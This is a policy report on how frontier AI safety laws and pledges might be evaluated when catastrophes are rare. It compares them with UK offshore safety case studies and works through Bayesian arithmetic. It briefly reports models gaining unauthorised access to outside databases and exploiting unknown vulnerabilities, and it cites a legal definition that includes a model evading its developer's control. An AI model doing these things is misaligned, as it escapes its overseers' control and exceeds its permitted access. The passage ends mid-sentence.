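# Evaluating frontier AI safety regulation when catastrophes are rare or unprecedented

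## What would it mean for a frontier AI safety rule to work?

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of laws, official codes and public pledges meant to keep the most capable artificial intelligence models from causing or enabling a catastrophe, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help or a large cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised. Most of it took effect in 2025 or later, and it applies to a small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. No AI model has yet caused an event on that scale, so evaluators cannot compare disasters before and after the rules took effect and need other evidence of whether the rules work.

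A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but it is hard to define exactly which models qualify. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models needlessly, while too narrow a one misses dangerous models. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The European Union's is a tenth of that, 10^25, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR.

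What counts as a catastrophe also varies from law to law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has the most explicit definition, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, gives it in full. "Catastrophic risk" there means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also play one of these parts in the incident:

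- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information available in much the same form from other public sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. It also seems to leave out harm that accumulates slowly, since ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $1 billion are not a single incident. European rules cover more outcomes than those of the American states, including infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center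 for Strategic and International Studies. So a rule that works under one jurisdiction's definition of harm might have no bearing on the harms that another covers.

A developer framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of risk. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model causes harm, such as a filter against misuse, a limit on who gets access, or a system that monitors the model's behaviour. A safety case is more demanding than a framework and gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of hazardous plants have written safety cases for decades, and in a full safety case regime the operator may not start until a regulator has accepted the argument. SB 53 requires no approval from a state office, and a developer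 may publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model.

### The main rules as of December 2026

All nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts redacted), assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. The nine frameworks differ mainly in who checks compliance.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its heavier duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. With each new frontier model, they must also release a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

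New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as much like the California law, but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. It also provides for an oversight office (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires this. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but removed it before the bills became law; developers there need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

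The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the EU's computing threshold and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories assess and manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also protect their models from theft, report serious incidents, and bring in independent evaluators for each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission began enforcement in August 2026.

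The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is a voluntary pledge that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which were announced in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to have held a board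 committee meeting on compliance. There is no date by which an auditor must finish.

### The evidence dilemma

Most of these rules require disclosure and leave the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. They do so because of what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may lock ineffective policies into law if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

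Suppose a legislature in 2026 requires one particular test for biological risk. Within a year, every new model might get a perfect score, so the test would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, but companies would keep running it because the law required it. Suppose instead that the legislature waits until someone has proved the danger beyond dispute. Waiting helps with road safety because each year brings more crashes to learn from, but when a catastrophe has never happened, the argument would be settled only by the catastrophe itself.

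SB 53 tries to address this problem by making companies produce evidence that can inform better rules later. The approach goes back to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get some power to verify what they say. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

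The argument is reasonable, but it has limits. A flawed disclosure rule does less harm than a flawed prescribed test, but disclosure lowers risk only if somebody acts on what it reveals. The companies under scrutiny also supply the evidence, and they may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and exempts these summaries from California's public records law. State officials will therefore know things that an outside evaluator will not. Other governments may be able to gain access too. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states pass confidential safety reports to one another through an existing platform for financial regulators.

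The dilemma is also less stark than it was in 2025. Ziosi and co-authors point out that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so part of the danger is now documented. Those events are good evidence of what models can do, but much weaker evidence about which rule would have stopped them.

### From a rule to a harm that does not happen

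The example from here on is a hypothetical law that forbids a developer to release a frontier model until it has tested whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The legislature hopes that the law will make companies test, that worrying results will make them add safeguards, that the safeguards will make a successful attack less likely, and that fewer people will die as a result. An evaluator can observe some of these steps far better than others.

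| Link | In the example | What an evaluator could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The testing law takes effect | Its text, its start date, the companies it covers, investigations and fines |
| Company conduct | A developer tests before release | Published frameworks and transparency reports; with inside access, test logs, staffing and records of release decisions |
| Safeguards | The developer adds a filter that blocks weapons questions | Whether the filter is running on release day, and how often skilled testers get past it |
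| Chance of harm | An attacker with access to the model is less likely to succeed | Nothing directly; only estimates from tests, models and expert judgement |
| Harm | An attack happens, or does not | Deaths, injuries and damage, and perhaps whether a model contributed |

The chain can break at any link. The developer might run a weak test. It might run a good one, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, since a law that only requires testing does not forbid this. The filter might stop amateurs but not the few people with the skill to use the answers. Or it might work perfectly, but the attacker uses another company's model. An evaluator who observes one link has to argue that all the later ones hold. This is harder for the chance of harm, because a probability can't be observed directly. Most years would pass without a catastrophe whether the yearly chance was 2% or 1%.

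Evaluators have terms for these difficulties, which the testing law can illustrate. The *base rate* is how often an event happens over a given period or amount of activity, estimated from past records. For airlines, it can be measured as crashes per million flights. There are no recorded biological attacks aided by a frontier model, but the record covers only a few years, so it is consistent with many different rates. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the law, for instance whether the developer would have tested anyway. *Attribution* means showing how much of a change was caused by the law rather than by customers, insurers, other laws or the company's own worries. *Additionality* is the part of a company's safety conduct that would not have occurred without the law. A *proxy outcome* is something measurable that stands in for the catastrophe, such as the share of weapons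 questions that get past the filter.

An invented example shows how much these distinctions matter. Ten developers each pose one unit of risk if they do no testing, and eight of them would test even without a law. Half of the developers that test add a filter, which removes 60% of their risk, so a developer that tests poses 0.7 units on average. Without the law, the total risk is 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 1 = 7.6 units. With the law, all ten test and the total is 7.0.

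Compliance is then 100%, additionality is two developers out of ten, and risk is about 8% lower than it would have been without the law. An evaluator who credited the law with the full effect of testing would compare 7.0 with 10 and report a 30% fall.

The result also depends heavily on the two holdouts. If they are reckless companies that pose three units of risk each, the same law cuts total risk from 11.6 to 9.8, or about 16%. If they treat the test as a formality and never add a filter, the law doesn't reduce risk at all, even though compliance is still 100%.

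### Compliance, conduct and risk

In public debates about AI rules, people often conflate whether a company complied with a rule, whether the rule changed the company's conduct, and whether risk fell. These questions require different evidence and can have different answers.

Compliance is the easiest to establish, and much of the new oversight will measure it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI transparency laws, likens the new auditors to financial accounting firms that verify safety protocols and legal compliance. Those checks are useful, but the standard behind them can change. SB 53 holds a company to a framework that the company wrote. If a developer weakens its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it then has to follow only the weaker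 version. The framework must still address every topic on the statute's list, but the law leaves much of the substance to the developer. A company could therefore comply perfectly while its protections get weaker. The gap between compliance and protection is plainer in the White House Accord, under which anyone can check on 31 December whether a company has hired an auditor, but the answer will reveal little about what the auditor later finds.

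State laws such as SB 53 probably change the conduct of the largest companies only slightly, at least in whether they have a safety framework at all. The lawmakers' findings at the head of SB 53, in AGORA's text, state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS observes more broadly that the heaviest state proposals failed, while the modest ones that mirror what industry already does became law. But a law can also work by keeping a company from dropping a practice under commercial pressure, say in 2027, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that effect because the practice would not have changed.

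Outside audits look more promising as a test of additionality, because Illinois is the only American state that requires them. But the European Code already included a call for independent evaluators, and less than three months after the Illinois signing, six of the companies pledged to the White House that they would hire external auditors. If a developer has an auditor at work in 2027, the reason could be the Illinois law, the European Code, the White House pledge or the company's own choice. It will be fairly easy to establish that the developer's conduct changed, but much harder to attribute the change to one of these rules.

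Whether a rule reduced risk matters most to the public, and a change in developers' conduct does not settle it. Danger may move to developers that the rule does not cover; the California legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. A rule has worked if risk is lower than it would have been without the rule, even if it is higher than before. Total risk may well rise under a good rule as models grow more capable and more people use them.

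## What did evaluations of industrial safety case regimes establish?

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry has worked under a safety case regime since 1993. Evaluators of the regime found good evidence that companies changed what they did and some evidence that risk fell, but they could not separate the effect of the rules from everything else that changed after a disaster. They faced the same question AI evaluators face now, whether risk is lower than it would have been without the rules. They had far better material to work with, including a known list of installations, thousands of recorded leaks and a regulator with files on every operator.

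### Piper Alpha and the rules that followed

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate escaped through a faulty flange on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, after workers restarted a pump that had been under maintenance. The vapour exploded, and 167 of the 229 people on board died (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*). Until then, British law had mostly prescribed precautions in detail, which gave operators little reason to work out what could go wrong on their own platforms.

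Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. He proposed that operators write a safety case for each installation, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy and judge the cases. Regulations requiring safety cases took effect on 31 May 1993. Each case had to show that the operator had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without a case that HSE had accepted.

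By that date HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The lack of refusals does not by itself show that HSE approved cases automatically, because it accepted many only after operators committed to major improvements. HSE's own files give some indication of how hard it pushed operators.

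### The regulator's 1995 evaluation

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had planned to evaluate the offshore safety case rules in 1997 or 1998, but its parent commission wanted an evaluation sooner. The resulting report, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), combined two studies of HSE's files with three surveys by Aberdeen University.

When HSE's assessors had a serious concern about a safety case, they sent the operator an issue note. By 31 March 1995 they had sent 13 notes that blocked acceptance until the operator resolved the problem, and 575 that might have blocked it. One operator had to replace six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. Changes like these cost from about £10,000 to about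 £8 million each. In a limited sample, about 10% of notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management. Operators answered the rest by clarifying their argument or sending more information.

The notes are the evaluation's most direct evidence that the regime led to changes operators would not otherwise have made, since each of these changes followed an objection from the regulator. They probably understate the regime's effect, because operators knew that assessors would probe their cases and had good reason to fix problems before submitting them. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but had no way to measure it.

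HSE's evaluation is better known for its risk figures, which come from 13 safety cases with enough data to compare the risk on an installation before and after the remedial work set out in the case. In each, the operator had used a risk model to estimate a worker's yearly chance of being killed, which can be multiplied by the number of workers to give the expected deaths per year. For instance, one steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board at a time, or about 310 workers counting those on leave. The operator put the yearly risk at 3.9 in 1,000 before the work and 0.83 in 1,000 after it, so expected deaths fell from about 1.2 a year to about 0.26. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4.0 to 1.19 a year, a cut of about 70%.

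The operators and their contractors supplied both figures, and the second was a forecast of the risk once all the planned work was complete, so nobody had observed the fall in risk. HSE argued that many of the errors in such models would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. An error that affects both figures equally would cancel out, such as a wrong assumption about how often valves fail, but an error about the remedial work itself would not. If an operator overestimated how well a new fire wall would protect its crew, only the second figure would be too low. Operators seeking acceptance also had a reason to be optimistic.

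In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, gives an example of how far such models could mislead. A gas platform's main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters. The risk model indicated that no changes were warranted, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise, and the platform ended up with stronger blast walls, stronger pipeline supports and a system that automatically releases pressure in an emergency.

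The 70% reduction was also uneven across installations. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of it. On the published figures for each installation, total expected deaths on the other ten fell by roughly half, from about 0.9 a year to about 0.4. The 13 installations employed only about 8% of the offshore workforce, and HSE picked them because their safety cases contained usable numbers, not because they were typical. The sample included no jack-up drilling rigs, a common type of installation.

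"Before" in these figures means before the remedial work in the safety case, not before the rules. If an operator had made a platform safer in 1990, that improvement was already in the starting figure and didn't count towards the cut. If it had planned to rebuild the platform in 1996 anyway, the rebuilding might count in full. So the 70% could overstate or understate what the rules achieved, even if every risk model was accurate.

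### Why HSE did not credit the rules alone

The Health and Safety Executive said several times that the reduction probably had more than one cause. The three old platforms, for example, were all being substantially modified, partly because of the safety case regime but also for commercial reasons and to get more out of the fields. Some of the risk reduction came from reorganising how the platforms processed oil and gas, which their owners might have done without any new safety law.

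Other laws were changing at the same time. The government had required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989 and introduced general rules on managing workplace safety in 1992, and new offshore rules on fire and explosion were still to come. Many companies had also made their own engineering changes after the disaster. Some larger ones were adopting new management methods across their international business, and one manager called the regulations' arrival a "happy coincidence".

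Researchers at Aberdeen University tried to separate these influences by surveying managers at 21 companies. Nine companies (43%) said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of the other 12, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. Because the regulations put Cullen's main proposals into law, the report and the regulations could be counted as one reform, which would raise the share to 90%. Both figures come from the managers' own accounts of why they acted, and neither measures how much safer any platform became.

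The overlap between the report and the regulations also produced an anticipation effect, in which companies changed their conduct because they expected a rule that did not yet exist. Cullen had described the safety case idea in detail in 1990. *CONTROL OF MAJOR HAZARDS OFFSHORE* (Barrell, 1992), a paper by the head of HSE's offshore division, dates HSE's consultative document to February 1992. Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* reported that operators knew the likely deadlines even before then, and that those with many installations were already worried about meeting them. Wilkinson describes one operator that expected the rules and redesigned its living quarters, building them on a separate structure linked to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge. It chose that distance by predicting how far the effects of a ruptured pipe would reach.

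Operators may improve safety in anticipation of new rules, which makes it hard to say when the "before" period ended. Suppose that the risk on a platform was 10 units in July 1988, 6 units when the rules took effect in 1993, and 4 units in 1995. An evaluator who measures from 1993 finds a fall of a third, and one who measures from 1988 finds a fall of 60%. If half of the early improvement was a response to the disaster and half was preparation for the law, the first evaluator misses 2 units of reduction that the rules caused, and the second wrongly credits the rules with 2 units that the disaster caused. Both may also be wrong to credit the rules with all of the last 2 units, since some of that reduction might have come from ordinary modernisation.

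Even the costs were hard to attribute. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the industry spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion between 1988 and 1995 on changes linked to the Cullen report, including £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion because of the safety case regulations. Many companies told the researchers that they found it hard to separate spending caused by the regulations from other spending. The industry's trade association put the cost of meeting the new offshore regulations as a whole at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. OPERATORS COMPLETE SAFETY IMPROVEMENTS* (1995).

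Others sometimes repeated HSE's results without its caution. The Oil & Gas Journal wrote that the evaluation had estimated a risk reduction of about 70% "through the safety case regime", a claim HSE had carefully avoided. HSE had also not specified what the industry would have looked like without the regulations. A later HSE study, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, did set out a counterfactual. It compared a 1996 amendment, which required independent checks of safety-critical equipment, with a hypothetical continuation of the older certification system.

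### Leaks of oil and gas, 1995 to 2011

The 1995 evaluation relied on models and interviews because major accidents were too rare to use as a measure. Oil and gas leaks are much more common, and they are a reasonable proxy for major accidents because Piper Alpha began with one. Acheampong and colleagues, economists at Aberdeen, report 4,294 leaks in British waters from 1992 to 2012, or about 215 a year. Of the total, 192 were major. The researchers reasoned that if the safety case rules made operators steadily better at controlling hazards, leaks should have become less frequent over time.

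They tested this with a regression for the years 1995 to 2011. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected leaks) = a + b × year + effects of type, location, depth and age + log(number of installations)

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation. The model includes the other characteristics because, for example, installations in deeper water leaked more. The rate ratio, e^b, is the leak rate in one year divided by the rate in the year before, so a ratio of 1 means no trend. The estimated ratio was 0.968, a fall of 3.2% a year, which would compound to about 40% over the whole period.

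The researchers then added the oil price as a variable. When the price is low, companies cut costs, sometimes including spending on safety, so the price might affect leaks regardless of the law. They also ran a negative binomial model. Their first model, a Poisson model, assumes that counts vary only as much as chance alone would produce, but the actual counts varied nearly four times as much. The negative binomial model allows for the extra variation and fitted the data considerably better.

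| Model | Rate ratio for the yearly trend (standard error) | The same with the oil price added |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.968 (0.007) | 0.992 (0.017) |
| Negative binomial | 0.964 (0.015) | 0.949 (0.029) |

Adding the oil price to the Poisson model removes most of the trend, leaving a fall of 0.8% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 2.5%. Adding it to the negative binomial model increases the estimated fall to about 5% a year, but the standard error nearly doubles and the result just misses statistical significance. These results don't establish that the oil price explains the decline, because the price rose strongly over the same years in which leaks fell, and the two trends are hard to separate with only 17 years of data.

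A straight-line trend also doesn't show when the decline happened. Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year's leak rate separately, and from 1996 to 2004 it stayed within about 8% of the 1995 level. By 2008 it had dropped to about 40% below that level. (The estimate for 2011, nearly five times the 1995 rate, looks like a data problem.) The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted the safety cases for existing installations by the end of 1995. If the rules reduced leaks, either the effect took ten years to appear, or much of it came before 1995 and the regression missed it. The later drop might also have had another cause, such as a new industry campaign or the revised regulations that came into force in 2006, which HSE reviewed in *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) PIR Report*.

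The data cannot show whether the regime caused the decline, because they include no years from before the rules and no comparison group, such as similar platforms in another country's waters. The "year" variable is supposed to capture the effect of the regime, but it also captures better technology, new working habits and anything else that changed steadily. The researchers had no figures for operators' maintenance spending, which are confidential, and did not know how HSE targeted its inspections. They conclude that the decline reflects the commitment of both the companies and the regulator. That may well be right, but the regression would probably have given much the same result if companies had improved for reasons unrelated to the regime.

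### Safety cases without a regulator

*The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry* (2019), a master's thesis that Ali wrote at the University of Hull, used both comparisons that were missing from the Aberdeen study. It examines a Middle Eastern national drilling company where Ali worked. The company wrote safety cases for some of its rigs, sometimes because the oil companies that hired the rigs asked for them. No law required these safety cases, and no regulator reviewed them.

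Six onshore rigs received safety cases in late 2015, and Ali compared their incident records for 2014 and 2015 with those for 2016 and 2017. The rigs had four major accidents in each period, which Ali defined to include events with a significant potential to kill, even if nobody died. Other incidents rose from 28 to 35, an increase that chance could easily explain (p = 0.489).

A separate study by Ali compared two offshore rigs that had held safety cases for years with four matched rigs that had none, using data from 2014 to 2017. The first rig with a safety case had two major accidents, the same as the average for its controls, and about half as many other incidents. The second had four major accidents, against an average of one for its controls, and slightly more incidents of other kinds. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ali concluded that the safety cases had not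 reduced the risk of major accidents.

That conclusion is too strong for such small numbers. The study could not have detected even a complete success. If the six onshore rigs had gone two years without a major accident, Ali's test would have given a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If safety cases had halved the accident rate, from four to an expected two, four or more accidents would still have occurred by chance about one time in seven. The rise in other incidents is also hard to interpret because, as Ali acknowledges, crews may have become more willing to report them.

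The thesis's questionnaire, which Ali sent to 50 supervisors on the ten rigs with safety cases, is more informative. Of the 42 who completed it, 76% saw gaps between what their rig's safety case required and what people did on the rig. Of those who answered the question, 63% had not read all of their own rig's safety case. Yet 83% thought the industry still needed safety cases. The thesis is therefore partly a study of documents that many supervisors had not fully read, and it has limited bearing on a regime in which a regulator sends back weak arguments and checks that platforms follow the ones it accepts. Wilkinson lists a competent and independent regulator among the basic features of a safety case system. Without one, an operator has much less reason to prepare the case rigorously.

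The lack of a regulator, however, makes the thesis more relevant to AI. California's SB 53 requires no official approval, so a developer there is in this respect closer to the drilling company than to a North Sea operator. Ali's survey is a warning that a company can have a safety document in place while many of the people responsible for applying it haven't read it through.

### What these industries had that AI lacks

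By the early 2000s, the people who knew safety case regimes best mostly thought they worked. Wilkinson reports near-universal support among managers and most of the workforce at hazardous sites, and says AUPEC's follow-up study, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), reaffirmed the positive conclusion of 1995. This agreement deserves some weight, since the managers were paying for the rules and complained freely about the paperwork. But Wilkinson wrote that major accidents were so rare that a definitive judgement might have to wait for historians. According to Ali, researchers who studied the safety reports of British chemical plants for HSE in 2006 found no tangible sign that the reports had reduced the risk of major accidents.

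These evaluators could not establish whether the regimes had caused changes in safety, even though conditions were much more favourable than those in AI. Platforms stay in place for decades, and one of the 13 installations in HSE's risk study had been running since 1968, so evaluators could at least estimate the risk on the same structure before and after the work. An AI developer may replace a frontier model within months, and the new model can have different abilities and safeguards.

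Offshore engineers also understood how a leak becomes a fire, and they had failure rates for valves, pipes and pumps, though they sometimes inferred more from the data than it supported. No comparable figures exist for how often a model's safeguards fail against a determined attacker, or for how many such attackers there are. Because there were about 215 leaks a year, the Aberdeen researchers could study a common event that was physically the same as the first step of the disaster. Nobody yet knows which AI incidents, if any, match the first step of a catastrophe in this way.

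The North Sea regulator could also stop an installation from operating. Operators needed it to accept their safety cases, so it recorded its objections in written issue notes. Most AI rules don't require a regulator's acceptance, so there will often be no record of what a developer first proposed, what an official objected to and what the developer then changed.

No AI disaster came just before the new AI laws, so evaluators will not have to separate a law's effect from the shock of a disaster, as evaluators of the offshore regime did after Piper Alpha killed 167 people. They will have just as much trouble accounting for changes made in anticipation of a law, since some developers may have adopted their early, voluntary frameworks partly because they expected one.

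## Why can years without a catastrophe not show that the rules work?

Suppose that the hypothetical law on testing for biological weapons has been in force for ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack. This is only slight evidence that the law works, because an attack was unlikely in that period even if the law achieved nothing. The law's supporters will probably cite it as proof anyway.

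### What ten quiet years are worth

Let a be the average number of catastrophes per year if the law does nothing, and b the average number if it works. If catastrophes arrive independently of each other and at a constant rate, the chance that T years pass without one is e^(−aT) for a useless law and e^(−bT) for a law that works. Dividing the chance under a working law by the chance under a useless one gives the likelihood ratio:

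e^(−bT) ÷ e^(−aT) = e^((a − b)T)

By Bayes' theorem, an evaluator multiplies their earlier odds that the law works by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 2% if the law does nothing (a) and 1% if it works (b). Halving the risk would be a considerable success. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82% if the law does nothing and 90% if it works. The likelihood ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.11, so an evaluator who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should raise that to 52.5% after those ten years.

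Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe (ln(20) ÷ 0.01). Even if the law removed the risk entirely, it would take about 150 years.

A catastrophe is stronger evidence than a quiet decade, but a single one isn't conclusive either. If n catastrophes happen in T years, the likelihood ratio becomes (b/a)^n × e^((a − b)T). With the same rates, each catastrophe halves this ratio.

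| Catastrophes in ten years | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the law works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 12% |

After one catastrophe, the evaluator should still give the law about a one in three chance of working. A law that halves the risk leaves a nearly 10% chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade, so catastrophes will happen under some good laws. The last row needs more caution because, even at the higher rate, three or more catastrophes would happen in only about one in 900 decades. An evaluator who saw three should suspect that both assumed rates were far too low.

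The table also uses only the number of disasters. Investigators of a real attack would learn much more, such as whether the attacker used a model that the law covered and whether its developer had run the test. Those details could show much more clearly than the count whether the law had failed or had never applied.

### If the risk is rising

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year. By the tenth year it is 51.2%. The yearly rates add up to 1.023 expected catastrophes over the decade, and the first seven years contribute only 0.127 of that, or about 12%.

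On this path, the probability of seven years without a catastrophe is 88%, but the probability of at least one in the next three years is 59%. If a law halved the rate of catastrophes throughout, seven years without one would be only 1.07 times as likely with the law as without it. For ten years, this likelihood ratio would be 1.67, with most of the evidence coming from the last three.

Comparing the years before and after a law can even make an effective law look harmful. Suppose the law takes effect at the start of the eighth year and immediately halves the risk. The chance of a catastrophe is 12% over the seven years before the law and 36% over the three years after it. A critic could correctly say that the danger grew after the law took effect, but without the law the chance over those three years would have been 59%.

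Nobody knows whether AI risk follows a curve like this. It could fall, for example if vaccines and cyber defences improve faster than attackers do, and then early years without a catastrophe would be more informative. But in those first years, a steady low risk and a rapidly growing one look much the same to an evaluator.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the same survival formula to a far longer record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, from which they infer that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. When they let the rate change over time, they find that survival limits only its average over the whole period. Their bounds hold for risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they warn that this record cannot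 rule out much higher risks from modern sources such as nuclear weapons. A decade without a catastrophe under a new AI law won't put a much better limit on the risk from AI, which is also new.

### If nobody knows the starting rate

So far the evaluator has known that a, the base rate without a working law, is 2%. For an event with no precedent, the base rate is unknown, and estimating it by dividing the number of past events by the number of years gives zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the variance of this estimate, the estimated rate divided by the number of years, which is also zero. An analyst who applied both formulas mechanically would conclude that a catastrophe was impossible and be certain of it. The paper also warns against assuming that nothing can happen that is worse than the worst event so far, a related mistake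 that the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

Because the starting rate is unknown, a quiet decade could also mean that there was never much danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the starting rate, a, is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per year, and that the law is equally likely to halve the rate or do nothing. After ten quiet years, the evaluator has learned more about the danger than about the law. The probability that the danger was high to begin with falls from 50% to 33%, while the probability that the law works rises only from 50% to 54%.

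Expert surveys are the most obvious source for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual, and at 12% if governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the figures were 21% and 12%.

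These pairs can stand in for a and b. At constant rates, a five-year risk of 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them corresponds to about 4.8% and 2.6% a year. Five years without a catastrophe would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.88 ÷ 0.785, or 1.12, in favour of the mitigations, and reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 130 catastrophe-free years. So even among experts who see a high risk and expect mitigations to cut it nearly in half, the absence of a catastrophe up to 2030 should change few minds about whether the mitigations worked.

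Saeri and co-authors describe their estimates as summaries of belief and not as calibrated frequencies. They described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of that gap must come from the definition. The threshold in California's SB 53 is far lower than any of these, so an evaluator of that law could not simply borrow the figures.

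Estimates of the most extreme outcomes vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 16.2%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority of high answers pulled up the average. The survey question set no deadline, so the answers cannot be converted into a yearly rate. The self-selected audience at the public event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% before it started. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates from prominent individuals that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

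### Building an estimate from parts

Some researchers try to improve on such guesses by breaking a catastrophe into steps that experts can judge separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps:

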